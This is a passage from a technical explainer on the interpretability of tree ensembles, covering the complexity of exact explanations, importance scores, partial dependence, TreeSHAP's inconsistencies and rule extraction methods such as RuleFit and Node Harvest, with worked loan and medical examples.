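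- For each of the four people, one tree votes "yes" if that person is on the team and "no" otherwise.
- Nine trees always vote "no".

There are 21 trees, so "yes" needs 11 votes.

| Team | Votes from the pair trees | Votes from the person trees | Total | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 8 | 0 | 8 | No |
| Ann, Ben | 8 | 2 | 10 | No |
| Ben, Cal, Dee | 4 | 3 | 7 | No |
| Ann, Ben, Cal | 8 | 3 | 11 | Yes |

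The forest predicts "yes" only for a team of at least three people who all get on. The empty set is therefore a sufficient reason for the empty team's "no" only if no such team exists. This is easy to check with four people, but deciding whether a large network contains a fully connected group of a given size is a classic NP-complete problem. Each tree is trivial to read, so all the difficulty comes from adding up the votes.

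### One-split trees escape

Ensembles of one-split trees avoid the problem because their score is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature. To check a sufficient reason, a program fixes the chosen features, gives each of the others its worst possible value, and adds up the score. No other combination of values for those features can give a worse score, because each feature affects the score independently.

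Suppose a score above 0 means approval, and an applicant's income, age and debt contribute 3, 1 and −0.5. Each feature's lowest possible contribution is −1. Fixing income alone guarantees a score of at least 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, so income is a sufficient reason for approval. Fixing age alone guarantees only 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, which is too low to ensure approval.

The smallest sufficient reason is also easy to find. The program fixes the features in order of how far their contributions could fall, largest first (4 for income, 2 for age and 0.5 for debt), and stops when approval is certain. For yes-or-no features, such an ensemble is a linear model, and Bassan and colleagues list the first three questions in their table as solvable in polynomial time for a single linear model.

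This simplicity can reduce accuracy even when the model doesn't need interactions between features, which one-split trees cannot represent. *Comment* (2008), a response to a review of boosting, points to simulations in which the separate effects of each feature were enough to describe the true boundary between the classes, yet boosted one-split trees often did substantially worse than larger trees. In one simulation, the one-split trees also overfitted, while the larger trees showed no sign of overfitting in the first 1,000 rounds.

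### A few trees can become one

Keeping the number of trees fixed also makes most of these questions tractable, even if the trees are large. Ordyniak and colleagues merge the trees into one by attaching a copy of the second tree to every leaf of the first, then a copy of the third to every leaf of the result, and so on. Each final leaf corresponds to one leaf from every original tree, and its label is the majority vote of those leaves. The methods for a single tree then work on the merged one.

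If each of *k* trees has at most *m* leaves, the merged tree has at most *m*<sup>*k*</sup> leaves. This is a polynomial in *m* for a fixed *k*, but with ten trees, doubling the number of leaves in each can multiply the work by 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024. A better method probably can't avoid this kind of growth altogether, because Bassan and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, no method for checking sufficient reasons has a running time in which the exponent of the model's size stays fixed as the number of trees grows.

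Finding the smallest sufficient reason is the exception, because it is NP-complete even for one tree. An algorithm can still find an irreducible sufficient reason in polynomial time when the number of trees is fixed.

### Allowing some exceptions

A sufficient reason has to hold for every combination of the other features, including combinations that never occur in practice. It can therefore become so long that the reader learns little from it. One remedy is to require only that the prediction stays the same with a probability of, say, 95% when the other features vary at random.

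Bassan, Huang and Katz explain that this relaxation does not make the search easier, because adding a feature can break a probabilistic guarantee, though it never breaks a strict one. Suppose a model predicts "yes" unless *A* is true and *B* is false, both features are equally likely to be true or false, and both are true for the case in question. With nothing fixed, the prediction is "yes" in 75% of cases. Fixing *A* lowers this to 50%, and fixing *B* as well raises it to 100%. A program therefore can't reliably find an irreducible reason of this kind by dropping features one at a time, and finding one is NP-hard even for a single decision tree.

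Explaining the whole model can be easier in this sense than explaining one prediction. A set of features can be scored by the probability that another case with the same values for those features gets the same prediction, averaged over all cases. In the example, the average is 62.5% with no features fixed, 75% with either *A* or *B*, and 100% with both. Bassan, Huang and Katz prove that adding a feature never lowers this average. When the probabilities come from a fixed data set, a program can find in polynomial time an irreducible set of features that reaches a chosen average, for tree ensembles as well as single trees. This set shows which features determine most predictions, but not the rules by which they do so.

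### What solvers do in practice

Hardness proofs concern the worst case, which can be an ensemble designed to be hard to explain, such as one with nine trees that always vote "no". Trained forests are not built this way, so the search for an explanation may be much faster on them.

To check a sufficient reason, a program can use a solver, a general tool for logical constraints, to look for a counterexample. The program describes the trees as constraints, adds a variable for each tree's vote, requires the votes to produce a different decision, and fixes the chosen features. Those features are sufficient if the solver proves that no case meets all these constraints, and insufficient if it finds one. Ji and Darwiche (2026), in *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI*, say that solver methods can handle more trees than any other exact approach but usually aim to find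 one explanation at a time.

A quicker check adds up the worst leaf value that each tree could still reach. *Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming* (2026) applies it to a boosted model of three trees that predicts one class if the total is above 0. The first tree's lowest leaf is −500. Fixing the answer to one question in each of the other two trees keeps the second tree at 300 or more and the third at 400. The total then cannot fall below 200, so those two answers are enough to guarantee the prediction.

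This check accepts only sufficient sets, but it can wrongly reject some of them. It can add the values of two leaves that no borrower could reach together, such as one for debts above 15 and another for debts below 8.

### Turning a forest into a circuit

Ji and Darwiche do most of the computation once, before anyone asks about a particular decision. They turn each tree into a logical circuit that is true for the cases in which the tree votes for a given class. They then connect these circuits through a sorting network, a fixed arrangement of small units that each put two votes in order. One output of a unit is true if either vote is a "yes", and the other is true only if both are. Together, the units put all the "yes" votes first, so with four trees, the network's second output is true when at least two of them vote for the class.

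Building these circuits took at most 7.1 seconds for any of the forests of 15 to 100 trees that Ji and Darwiche tested, and at most 324 seconds for forests of 1,000 trees. Further processing turns the circuits into a second form, which takes much longer to build but lets a program list every sufficient reason for a decision and the smallest changes that would flip it. The table shows the size and building time of this second form, averaged over the classes, for six of the 19 data sets.

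| Data set | Features | Trees | Nodes in the forest | Nodes in the circuit | Seconds to build | Sufficient reasons per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mofn-3-7-10 (artificial) | 10 | 100 | 2,904 | 22 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Iris flowers | 4 | 100 | 1,084 | 119 | 3.9 | 1 |
| Thyroid disease | 21 | 100 | 2,092 | 293,176 | 2,228 | 3.5 |
| Wine | 13 | 25 | 403 | 2,560,011 | 3,155 | 40 |
| Ionosphere | 34 | 16 | 270 | 581,795 | 455 | 761 |
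| Waveform | 21 | 9 | 279 | 341,053 | 156 | 45 |

The number of trees is a poor guide to how hard an ensemble is to explain. The artificial data have ten yes-or-no features, so only 1,024 cases are possible, and the 100 trees collapse into 22 nodes. The 25 trees for the wine data have 403 nodes in total but expand into more than two and a half million.

Once the circuit exists, explaining a decision is usually quick. Listing all the sufficient reasons took less than 0.04 seconds on average for 13 of the 19 data sets, although it took 77 seconds for ionosphere. The trees in these forests were at most four levels deep. Many forests in practice have hundreds of fully grown trees, and these times do not show that the method would work on them.

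Even when exact explanations can be found, someone has to choose which one to give. In the ionosphere forest, a typical decision had 761 irreducible sufficient reasons, all of them correct. Two people with the same case could therefore receive different explanations without either being misled about the model.

The decisions were fragile, since on every data set changing the right one or two features would flip the average decision. The method counts how many features change but not by how much, so a single change could be a small rise in income or an impossibly large one.

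### Few deep trees or many shallow ones

Bassan and colleagues advise people who want exact explanations to use fewer, deeper trees, because the number of leaf combinations depends much more on how many trees there are than on their size.

A person reading the trees directly might prefer the opposite. An ensemble of 128 trees with eight leaves each has the same total number of leaves as an ensemble of two trees with 512 leaves each. If the trees are balanced, a reader has to follow three questions in each small tree and nine in each large one. In the experiment by Piltaver and colleagues, the depth of the leaf that people had to reach mattered more than anything else about the tree, so each small tree is easier to read. But the prediction depends on every tree in the ensemble, so working it out would take 384 questions with the small trees and 18 with the large ones.

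Using only a few trees also gives up part of the accuracy that averaging provides.

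## What importance scores, response curves and Shapley values recover

An exact explanation of an ensemble of several hundred trees is often impractical, so people usually rely on summaries. A summary keeps every tree in the model but describes the model briefly, for example with one number per feature or a curve. Summaries are usually quick to calculate, but all of them leave out part of how the model works, and some are misleading when features are correlated.

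### Impurity importance

An impurity-based importance score measures how much the splits on a feature reduce impurity, which is the spread of outcomes within a group of cases. A program adds up the reductions from all the splits on that feature and averages the total over the trees. Training already calculates these reductions, so the score can be computed from the trained trees alone. Each feature gets one score, and the scores are often rescaled to add up to 1. The score doesn't show whether higher values of the feature raise or lower the prediction, or for which cases the feature matters.

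In the first loan tree, splitting on age reduced the squared error by 1.875 and splitting on income by 1.05, so age gets 64% of the importance and income 36%. In the tree grown without one of the defaulters, income gets 71% and age 29%. Averaging the two trees gives age and income almost equal scores, so one borrower has less influence on the ensemble's scores than on a single tree's.

Scornet (2020) proved in *Trees, forests, and impurity-based variable importance in regression* that impurity-based importance scores divide the variance of the outcome cleanly among the features if the features are independent and do not interact. Scornet argues that otherwise a feature's importance is not well defined.

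*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) gives an example of how an interaction can affect importance scores. A tree predicts a disease risk of 80 for people with both a fever and a cough, and 0 for everyone else. The four combinations of symptoms are equally common. The tree splits on fever first, which reduces the average squared error by 400, and then on cough, which reduces it by a further 800. Cough therefore gets twice the importance score of fever, although the two symptoms affect the prediction in the same way.

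Now suppose that everyone with a cough has 10 points more risk than before. Cough matters more, so the tree splits on it first. Its importance score falls as a result, because the first split reduces the error by only 625, while the later split on fever reduces it by 800.

Impurity importance also favours features with many possible splits. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007), in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, warned that forest scores are unreliable when features differ in their scale or number of categories. Li and Melikechi (2026), in *Just add noise*, proved that this bias arises in a simple case where the outcome is the sum of a continuous feature *X*, a feature *Z* that is either −1 or 1, and noise, all with a variance of 1. *X* and *Z* should get equal scores. But once a branch has split on *Z*, *Z* is constant within each group, so all later splits must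 use *X*, including the ones that only fit noise. With enough data, splits on *Z* in a fully grown tree account for one unit of variance and splits on *X* for two, which gives scores of 1/3 and 2/3.

They correct this by adding a tiny random number to each value of *Z*, too small to mix up the two categories. *Z* then has as many possible splits as *X*, and both scores approach 1/2, although the trees still fit the noise.

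Li and Melikechi also simulated data with 200 cases and 50 features, 25 continuous and 25 yes-or-no, with five of each type affecting the outcome. Ordinary forests regularly ranked all the continuous features above the yes-or-no ones. In the simplest version of the simulation, the added noise raised the chance that a relevant feature outscored an irrelevant one from 80% to 94%. It made little difference to XGBoost's rankings, and on 51 real data sets it hardly changed either method's prediction errors.

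### Permutation importance

Permutation importance measures how much a trained model relies on a feature to predict correctly. A program shuffles one feature's values among cases with known outcomes and records how much the error rises. Breiman did this with the out-of-bag cases of each tree, so that no tree was tested on its own training data. A feature that the trees used only to fit noise should therefore get a score near zero. Each feature again gets a single number, which doesn't show whether higher values of the feature raise or lower the prediction.

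His clearest example used the records of 435 members of the US Congress on 16 votes to predict whether each was a Republican or a Democrat. Shuffling the fourth vote tripled the error. A forest that used only this vote misclassified 4.3% of the members, about the same as a forest with all 16. In this case, the importance scores led to a simple model that predicts party from a single vote.

The diabetes data were less straightforward. The second feature had by far the highest importance score, followed by the eighth and then the sixth. Breiman checked these scores by growing new forests on selected features.

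| Features used | Test error |
|---|---|
| Second only | 29.7% |
| Second and eighth | 29.4% |
| Second and sixth | 26.4% |
| All eight | 23.1% |

The eighth feature looked more important than the sixth, but it added almost nothing to a forest that already had the second feature. It carried some of the same information as the second, so the full forest used it even though a new forest trained without it would predict almost as well.

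Correlated features can also lower one another's importance scores. Suppose the outcome equals a feature with a variance of 1, and the model predicts the outcome exactly. Shuffling the feature raises the average squared error by 2. If the data contain an exact copy of the feature and the model gives each version half the weight, shuffling either one raises the error by only 0.5. Each version scores a quarter as much as the original feature did alone, although the information is just as useful. *Correcting Variable Importance Scored by Random Forests* (2026) describes this masking as a serious problem and proposes leaving the correlated features out when calculating a feature's score.

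Correlation can also inflate a feature's importance. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, simulated 2,000 cases with ten features and a known linear formula. Five features had a coefficient of 1, and two of them had a correlation of 0.9 with each other. Random forests ranked these two above the other three, and often above a feature with a coefficient of 1.2. When all the features were independent, the forests ranked them correctly. Linear regression ranked them correctly with or without the correlation.

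Hooker and Mentch attribute this to the unrealistic cases that shuffling creates. If a model uses both sex and pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy values means testing the model on as many pregnant men as pregnant women. The training data contain no pregnant men, so each tree bases its predictions for them on training cases that may be very different. The resulting errors add to the shuffled feature's importance score. A linear regression avoids this problem when the true relationship is linear, because its formula still holds where there are no data. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, identified another cause, which is that trees tend to select correlated features as they are grown.

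Whether correlation raises or lowers a score probably depends on whether the features share a single effect, like the exact copies, or each have their own, as in the simulation. Hooker and Mentch recommend removing the feature and training a new model, or shuffling it only among cases with similar values of the other features. Retraining avoids the unrealistic cases but requires a new model for every feature. It also gives each of two exact copies a score of about 0, since either can replace the other.

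### Partial dependence curves

Friedman's partial dependence curves show how the average prediction changes with a feature. To draw the curve for income, a program sets every case's income to the same value, keeps the other features unchanged and averages the model's predictions. It repeats this for other incomes. The example below shows the calculation for the three-tree loan ensemble and two applicants.

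| Income (thousands) | Aged 30, debt of 10 | Aged 50, debt of 20 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| 40 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| 50 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.67 |

The last column is the partial dependence curve. It shows that a higher income raises the average prediction, but not that raising income from 30 to 50 adds 0.23 for the younger applicant and only 0.03 for the older one. If a feature raised the prediction for half the applicants and lowered it equally for the rest, the curve would be flat. Plotting a separate line for each applicant, as in the middle columns, shows these differences. For an additive model the lines are all parallel, so the average curve shows the feature's effect on every applicant.

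Partial dependence also relies on unrealistic cases. The average at an income of 200 includes predictions for people who could hardly earn that much, such as 18-year-olds, and the training data may contain nobody of that age with that income.

### Dividing one prediction among the features

Importance scores and curves describe the model as a whole, whereas Shapley values divide a single prediction among the features. They come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its players. The calculation needs the model, the case in question and a set of typical cases for comparison. Let *v*(*S*) be the expected prediction when only the features in the set *S* are known. Start with no features, add them one at a time in random order, and record how much the expected prediction changes when feature *i* joins. The Shapley value is the average of this change over all possible orders:

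$$
\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].
$$

*N* is the set of all *M* features, and the fraction is the probability that exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. The Shapley values of all the features add up to the difference between this prediction and the average prediction.

Take a person with both a fever and a cough in the first disease model. The average risk is 20. If only the fever is known, the expected risk is 40, because half of the people with a fever also have a cough. If only the cough is known, it is also 40, and with both it is 80. The Shapley value of fever is therefore

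$$
\phi_{\text{fever}}=\tfrac12(40-20)+\tfrac12(80-40)=30 .
$$

Cough also gets 30, and the two values add up to the rise from 20 to 80. In the version where a cough adds 10 points, fever still gets 30 and cough gets 35, so the more important feature now has the higher value. Lundberg and colleagues asked 34 people online to divide the 60 points in the first model between the symptoms, and the most common answer was an equal split.

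However, the two values do not show that the symptoms interact. A reader who sees "fever: 30" might expect the risk to fall from 80 to 50 if the fever went away, but the model predicts 0 for someone with only a cough. A fuller account would give 20 points to each symptom and another 20 to having both. The Shapley values split those last 20 points equally between the symptoms. Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees*, recommend reporting such interactions separately, because neither Shapley values nor partial dependence curves fully describe a model. This can make the explanation long, since 20 features have 190 pairs.

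### What it means for a feature to be unknown

The Shapley formula does not specify how to calculate a prediction when some features are unknown. The interventional definition fills in the missing values from typical cases, regardless of the known features, while the conditional definition uses only typical cases that match the known features.

Suppose a model predicts 1 for people with a high income and 0 for everyone else, and ignores savings. Half of all people have a high income, half have high savings, and 90% of those with high savings have a high income. For someone with both, the interventional Shapley values are 0.5 for income and 0 for savings. The conditional Shapley values are 0.3 for income and 0.2 for savings, because knowing only that someone has high savings raises the expected prediction from 0.5 to 0.9.

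The interventional values correctly describe what the model uses, but like permutation importance, they can depend on its predictions for unrealistic combinations of feature values. The conditional values avoid those combinations but can credit a feature that the model never uses. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) uses two real applications to argue that neither definition is always right. A lender checking whether a model relies on a forbidden feature would probably want the interventional definition, while a researcher studying which measurements carry information about a disease might prefer the conditional one.

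### Why TreeSHAP is fast

The Shapley formula sums over every possible set of features, and 100 features have about 10<sup>30</sup> sets. Lundberg and colleagues introduced TreeSHAP, an algorithm that avoids going through them one by one.

1. It handles each tree separately, because the Shapley values of a sum of trees are the sums of the trees' own values.
2. For each leaf, it considers only the features on the path to that leaf. A known feature either allows the case to follow the path or rules it out. For an unknown feature, the algorithm uses the share of training cases that went in that direction at the split.
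3. It groups sets of features by size, since the weight in the formula depends only on size, and updates the totals for each size as it moves down the tree.

For *T* trees with at most *L* leaves each and a depth of at most *D*, computation time grows in proportion to *TLD*² instead of *TL*2<sup>*M*</sup>, where *M* is the number of features. With 1,000 trees of depth ten and 100 features, explaining a prediction took 0.08 seconds.

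The proof by Bassan and colleagues that exact Shapley values are #P-hard for ensembles does not contradict this, because it is about ensembles that vote. A majority vote is not a sum, so the first step does not apply to them. The difficulty also depends on how an unknown feature is defined, as Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) show in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*. In the table, "hard" means NP-hard or #P-hard.

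| How the trees combine | Definition | Independent features | Probabilities from a data set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum or average | Interventional | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| Sum or average | Conditional | Polynomial time | Hard |
| Majority vote | Either | Hard | Hard |

TreeSHAP can therefore explain a forest's average probability or a boosted model's log-odds, but not the yes-or-no decision that follows from them. Lundberg and colleagues first presented TreeSHAP as a way to calculate conditional values. In *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020) proved that calculating these values exactly from a data set is #P-hard. Under standard assumptions, then, no correction to the algorithm could make it both exact and fast for every tree.

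### Same predictions, different explanations

The shares in TreeSHAP's second step depend on the order of the splits. Suppose a tree predicts 1 for borrowers with high income and low debt, and 0 for everyone else. Of ten past borrowers, four have high income and low debt, four have low income and high debt, one is high on both, and one is low on both. The table explains a prediction of 1. Every row starts from 0.4, the expected prediction when neither income nor debt is known.

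| Method | Income known | Debt known | Shapley value of income | Shapley value of debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Conditional | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| TreeSHAP, tree splits on income first | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| TreeSHAP, tree splits on debt first | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.45 |

The two trees always make the same predictions, but this version of TreeSHAP, known as path-dependent, gives the feature a tree splits on first three times as much credit as the other. It treats one feature as the conditional definition would and the other as the interventional definition would. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar pair of trees, for which the most important feature differed in a sizeable share of cases. US lenders must tell refused applicants the main reasons for the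 decision, as the paper notes, so a difference like this could change the reason an applicant hears.

Liu and colleagues measured how far this shortcut departs from an exact interventional calculation. They trained XGBoost on 96 data sets and broke its predictions down into separate effects and interactions. In 33 of the data sets, the importance of some leading components differed by more than 30% between the two methods. In the exact calculation on census data, being of prime working age slightly raised the predicted chance of a high income for husbands but not for wives. The shortcut showed no effect for either. In simulations with correlated features, more data did not remove the error in the shortcut's Shapley values.

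A second version of TreeSHAP calculates interventional values by comparing each case with a set of background cases. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that the two versions give different results whenever features are correlated. The interventional version does not depend on split order, but it takes longer. In experiments by Liu and colleagues with 20 trees and 8,000 cases, used both as background and as cases to explain, the interventional version took 295 seconds and the path-dependent version took 0.09 seconds. Their own exact method took 1.3 seconds.

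Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026), in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, say that the path-dependent version is still the most widely used because it is efficient. Their new algorithm, now merged into XGBoost, calculates the same values up to about ten times faster on conventional processors, but it does not reduce the inconsistency.

Shapley values can also be unstable when the trees' splits stay fixed. Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, report that small changes to the training data can greatly alter the values for some individuals. They suggest giving a range for each value. They add a few hypothetical cases with unknown outcomes to the leaves and calculate the lowest and highest Shapley values that could result. Adding one such case to the loan-tree leaf where two of five borrowers defaulted would change the estimated risk there to either 33% or 50%.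 A range that included zero would mean that even the direction of a feature's contribution was uncertain.

### Past cases as an explanation

A lender can also explain a prediction by pointing to past borrowers. A forest's numerical prediction is a weighted average of training outcomes, so a program can list the training cases with the largest weights using only the trees and a record of which training cases are in each leaf. In the two-tree example, the predicted risk of 26% for a young borrower with a higher income was based on the outcomes of ten past borrowers. The four with the largest weights accounted for 62% of the total weight.

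Such a list helps when a few cases carry most of the weight and the reader can judge how relevant they are. A doctor could look up four earlier patients and notice that they all had a condition the new patient doesn't have, even if the model has no feature for it. The list does not show which features made the trees treat these patients as similar to the new one.

In a large forest, hundreds of past cases may share the weight in a prediction. Suppose 500 fully grown trees each have one training case per leaf. If the new case shares a leaf with the same past case in 200 of them, that past case has 40% of the weight and is clearly worth showing. If every tree leads to a different past case, each has 0.2%, and a list of the top five accounts for only 1% of the weight. The smoothing that can make a forest more accurate spreads the weight over more cases, which makes such a list less informative.

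The effective number of neighbours, the measure of smoothing that Curth and colleagues use, is an unreliable guide to how many cases to show. If one case has 40% of the weight and 300 others have 0.2% each, the effective number is about 6, but covering 90% of the weight takes 251 cases. Stating what share of the weight the listed cases cover is more useful.

Curth and colleagues show that a boosted model's predictions can also be written in this form, but the weights are harder to interpret because later trees correct earlier ones. In the boosting example with four cases, the prediction for *x* = 3 after three trees gives the case at *x* = 1 a weight of −0.03. If the splits stayed the same, a higher outcome for that case would slightly lower the prediction, so presenting the case to a reader as a similar past case makes little sense.

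## Turning an ensemble into a model people can read

Importance scores, curves and Shapley values describe an ensemble without replacing it. A more ambitious approach is to build a model small enough to read in full. Ways to do this include selecting a few rules from the ensemble's trees, replacing all the trees with one, and restricting boosting from the start so that its trees add up to a simple model.

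A small model is faithful to an ensemble if it makes the same predictions. It can be accurate without being faithful, and accuracy is enough if the small model takes over the decisions. If the ensemble still makes them, an unfaithful model may explain a decision that the ensemble never made.

### Writing trees as a sum of rules

Every point in a tree below the first question corresponds to a rule that holds for the cases reaching it. A tree with *t* leaves has 2(*t* − 1) such points, so the three loan trees from earlier have 12. Many of these rules overlap, and six of them plus a constant are enough to reproduce the ensemble's average exactly:

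$$
\begin{aligned}
F={}&0.633+0.033\,[\text{income}>35]+0.1\,[\text{income}>35,\ \text{debt}<15]\\
&-0.033\,[\text{age}<35]-0.1\,[\text{age}<35,\ \text{income}\le 45]\\
&-0.2\,[\text{debt}>8]+0.167\,[\text{debt}>8,\ \text{age}>28].
\end{aligned}
$$

A bracket equals 1 if all its conditions hold and 0 otherwise. The applicant aged 30 with an income of 40 and a debt of 10 meets every condition, so the terms add up to 0.6, as before.

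A real ensemble has thousands of terms, so a readable model must leave most of them out. Dropping even small terms can change decisions. In this example, removing the two terms of 0.033 would move no prediction by more than 0.033. But the prediction for applicants aged between 28 and 35 with an income of 35 or less and a debt above 8 would rise from 0.47 to 0.5, and the lender would approve people whom the ensemble refuses.

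Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, let a regression choose the rules and recalculate their weights. Their method, RuleFit, turns every point of every tree into a rule *r*<sub>*k*</sub>(*x*), which is 1 or 0, and then solves

$$
\min_{a}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}L\Big(y_i,\ a_0+\sum_{k=1}^{K}a_k r_k(x_i)\Big)+\lambda\sum_{k=1}^{K}|a_k| .
$$

The first part is the loss on the training data. The second is the lasso penalty, which grows with the size of every weight and sets most of them to exactly zero. A larger λ leaves fewer rules. RuleFit can also include the features themselves as straight-line terms, because approximating a steady rise with rules takes many small steps.

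On 100 simulated regression problems with 10,000 cases each, RuleFit was slightly more accurate on average than ordinary boosting with the same number of trees. It started with 5,000 rules from 500 trees and typically gave a non-zero weight to about 10% of them, or about 500. That is too many to take in at once, so Friedman and Popescu suggest ranking the rules and examining the most important. They score each rule by the size of its weight times √(*s*(1 − *s*)), where *s* is the share of training cases that satisfy it, so a rule that applies to nearly every case or almost none scores low unless its weight is large.

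### Averages of groups

A RuleFit weight can be hard to interpret, because it is a correction that depends on all the other rules. A group with high outcomes can even have a negative weight if other rules have already raised its prediction too far. Meinshausen (2010), in *Node harvest*, avoids this by making every prediction a weighted average of group averages. Let *μ*<sub>*g*</sub> be the average outcome of the training cases that satisfy rule *g*. Node Harvest chooses the weights by solving

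$$
\min_{w\ge 0}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(y_i-\sum_{g}w_g\,\mu_g\,[x_i\in g]\Big)^2
\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{g}w_g\,[x_i\in g]=1\ \text{ for every training case } i .
$$

There is no penalty to tune, but most of the weights still come out as zero.

Meinshausen applied the method to 250 runs of a climate model, each with different values for 29 settings, to predict the change in average temperature over 50 years. The method gave weight to 14 of 1,000 candidate groups of runs. One new run belonged to five of these groups, which had average changes of 1.98, 1.97, 1.94, 2.30 and 2.14 degrees and weights of 0.37, 0.24, 0.21, 0.11 and 0.06. The prediction was the weighted average of those changes, 2.01 degrees. A reader can check this by hand and look up the runs in each group.

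Meinshausen also compared the methods on 15 data sets, giving RuleFit's lasso and Node Harvest the same candidate rules, each using at most two features. For five of these data sets, the table shows the percentage of variance in new outcomes that each model failed to explain.

| Data set | Forest | RuleFit | Node Harvest | One tree | Rules kept by RuleFit | Rules kept by Node Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
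| Fuel efficiency | 15 | 16 | 20 | 24 | 38 | 56 |
| Boston house prices | 14 | 18 | 25 | 30 | 60 | 74 |
| Los Angeles ozone | 27 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 32 | 97 |
| Diabetes | 55 | 58 | 59 | 71 | 36 | 75 |
| Parkinson's symptoms | 20 | 53 | 69 | 33 | 97 | 15 |

Both methods were usually less accurate than the forest but more accurate than the single tree. On the Parkinson's data they were much worse than either, possibly because two features per rule were too few. When Meinshausen added heavy noise to the training outcomes, Node Harvest did best on ten of the 15 data sets. For house prices, it left 39% of the variance unexplained, compared with 46% for the forest. Its predictions are averages over groups of at least five cases, so it cannot fit individual noisy outcomes closely.

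Several dozen overlapping rules are still a lot to read. A breast cancer model with 22 groups was closer to a usable size. It misclassified 3.6% of new cases, compared with 3.3% for a forest and 5.5% for a single tree.

### Ten rules from 32,000

In *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles*, Liu, Mazumder and Radchenko (2025) limit the number of rules directly and choose their lengths at the same time. In their main example, they predict household income using the 2022 General Social Survey, which has 4,000 respondents and 15,000 features. They measure accuracy by *R*², the share of the variance in new outcomes that a model explains.

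| Model | Rules | *R*² |
|---|---|---|
| One decision tree | 4 | 0.28 |
| 500 boosted trees, six levels deep | 32,000 | 0.55 |
| Rules extracted from the boosted trees | 10 | 0.50 |

The 32,000 rules are the branches of the boosted trees, with 64 branches in each tree. Ten rules recovered more than four-fifths of the ensemble's advantage over the single tree, and many of the ten were shorter than the original branches.

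To choose the rules, the method gives each point *i* in each tree a switch *z*<sub>*i*</sub>, which is 1 if the rule ending there is kept and 0 if not, and a weight *w*<sub>*i*</sub>. Let *m*<sub>*i*</sub>(*x*) be the average training outcome at that point if case *x* reaches it, and 0 otherwise, with all outcomes measured from the overall mean. The method solves

$$
\min_{w,\,z}\ \frac12\sum_{k=1}^{n}\Big(y_k-\sum_i w_i\,m_i(x_k)\Big)^2+\frac{1}{2\gamma}\sum_i w_i^2
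\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i a_i z_i\le K,\qquad w_i=0\ \text{ if }\ z_i=0 .
$$

The method also cannot keep both a point and any point below it in the same tree. The first part of the formula measures the error and the second discourages large weights. *K* is a limit on the selected rules, and *a*<sub>*i*</sub> is how much rule *i* counts toward it. If every rule counts as 1, a limit of 20 allows 20 rules. If each rule counts as its number of conditions, the same limit allows 20 one-condition rules or five four-condition rules, so the method favours short ones.

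Problems of this kind are hard for general-purpose software. A specialized program chose 20 rules from 100 small trees in under two seconds, while the commercial solver Gurobi had not finished the same task after three hours. A faster approximate version of the program handles ensembles with about 100,000 points.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on 25 data sets with boosted trees three, five and seven levels deep. Compared with the full ensemble, the median relative loss in *R*² was about 10% with ten rules and about 5% with 25. The method's *R*² was roughly 8% higher than that of the best competing extraction method for trees of depth three, 20% higher for depth five and 50% higher for depth seven. They credit this advantage to the method's ability to shorten rules, which they say RuleFit lacks. But Friedman and Popescu's original RuleFit made rules from points inside the trees as well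 as from leaves, so it could already choose short ones. The comparison may understate what RuleFit can do.

In a hospital example, a model trained on about 70% of 21,023 admissions predicts how long a patient will stay in intensive care. A single tree had an *R*² of 0.21, 1,000 boosted trees had 0.32, and ten extracted rules had 0.31. The rules form a scorecard: the reader starts from the average stay and adds the figure for each rule that applies. Five of the ten rules are shown here.

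| Patient in the first 24 hours | Change in predicted stay |
|---|---|
| On mechanical ventilation, at least 9 diagnoses, at least 10 readings of breath volume | +2.93 days |
| On mechanical ventilation, not first admitted to the cardiac surgery unit, no non-invasive ventilation | +2.35 days |
| On mechanical ventilation, at least 17 diagnoses, no pressure-support ventilation | +3.05 days |
| Peak plateau pressure in the airways of 23.35 or less | −1.82 days |
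| At most 7 diagnoses | −0.85 days |

A patient who meets the first three rules and none of the other seven has a predicted stay 8.33 days above the average. All three rules involve ventilation, so no single rule's figure gives the effect of ventilation on the prediction. The figures also don't show that ventilation prolongs a stay, since the sickest patients are the ones who need it.

All these methods fit the rules to the observed outcomes, not to the ensemble's predictions, so a high *R*² does not guarantee that the rules are faithful to the ensemble. If the ensemble's income predictions were the best possible with those features, the ten-rule model's extra error, 0.05 of the variance in income, would equal the average squared gap between the two models' predictions. A typical gap would then be √0.05, or about 22%, of the standard deviation of income. The two models could therefore differ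 substantially on one household even though the overall loss of accuracy is small.

### Whether the same rules return

Nearly identical branches, such as "income above 35" and "income above 36", hold for almost the same people. The lasso may keep either one, and a small change in the data can reverse the choice. Bénard, Biau and colleagues (2020) say in *Interpretable Random Forests via Rule Extraction* that RuleFit and Node Harvest typically produce lists of 30 to 50 rules. The lists differ from run to run even on the same data, because the underlying trees are random.

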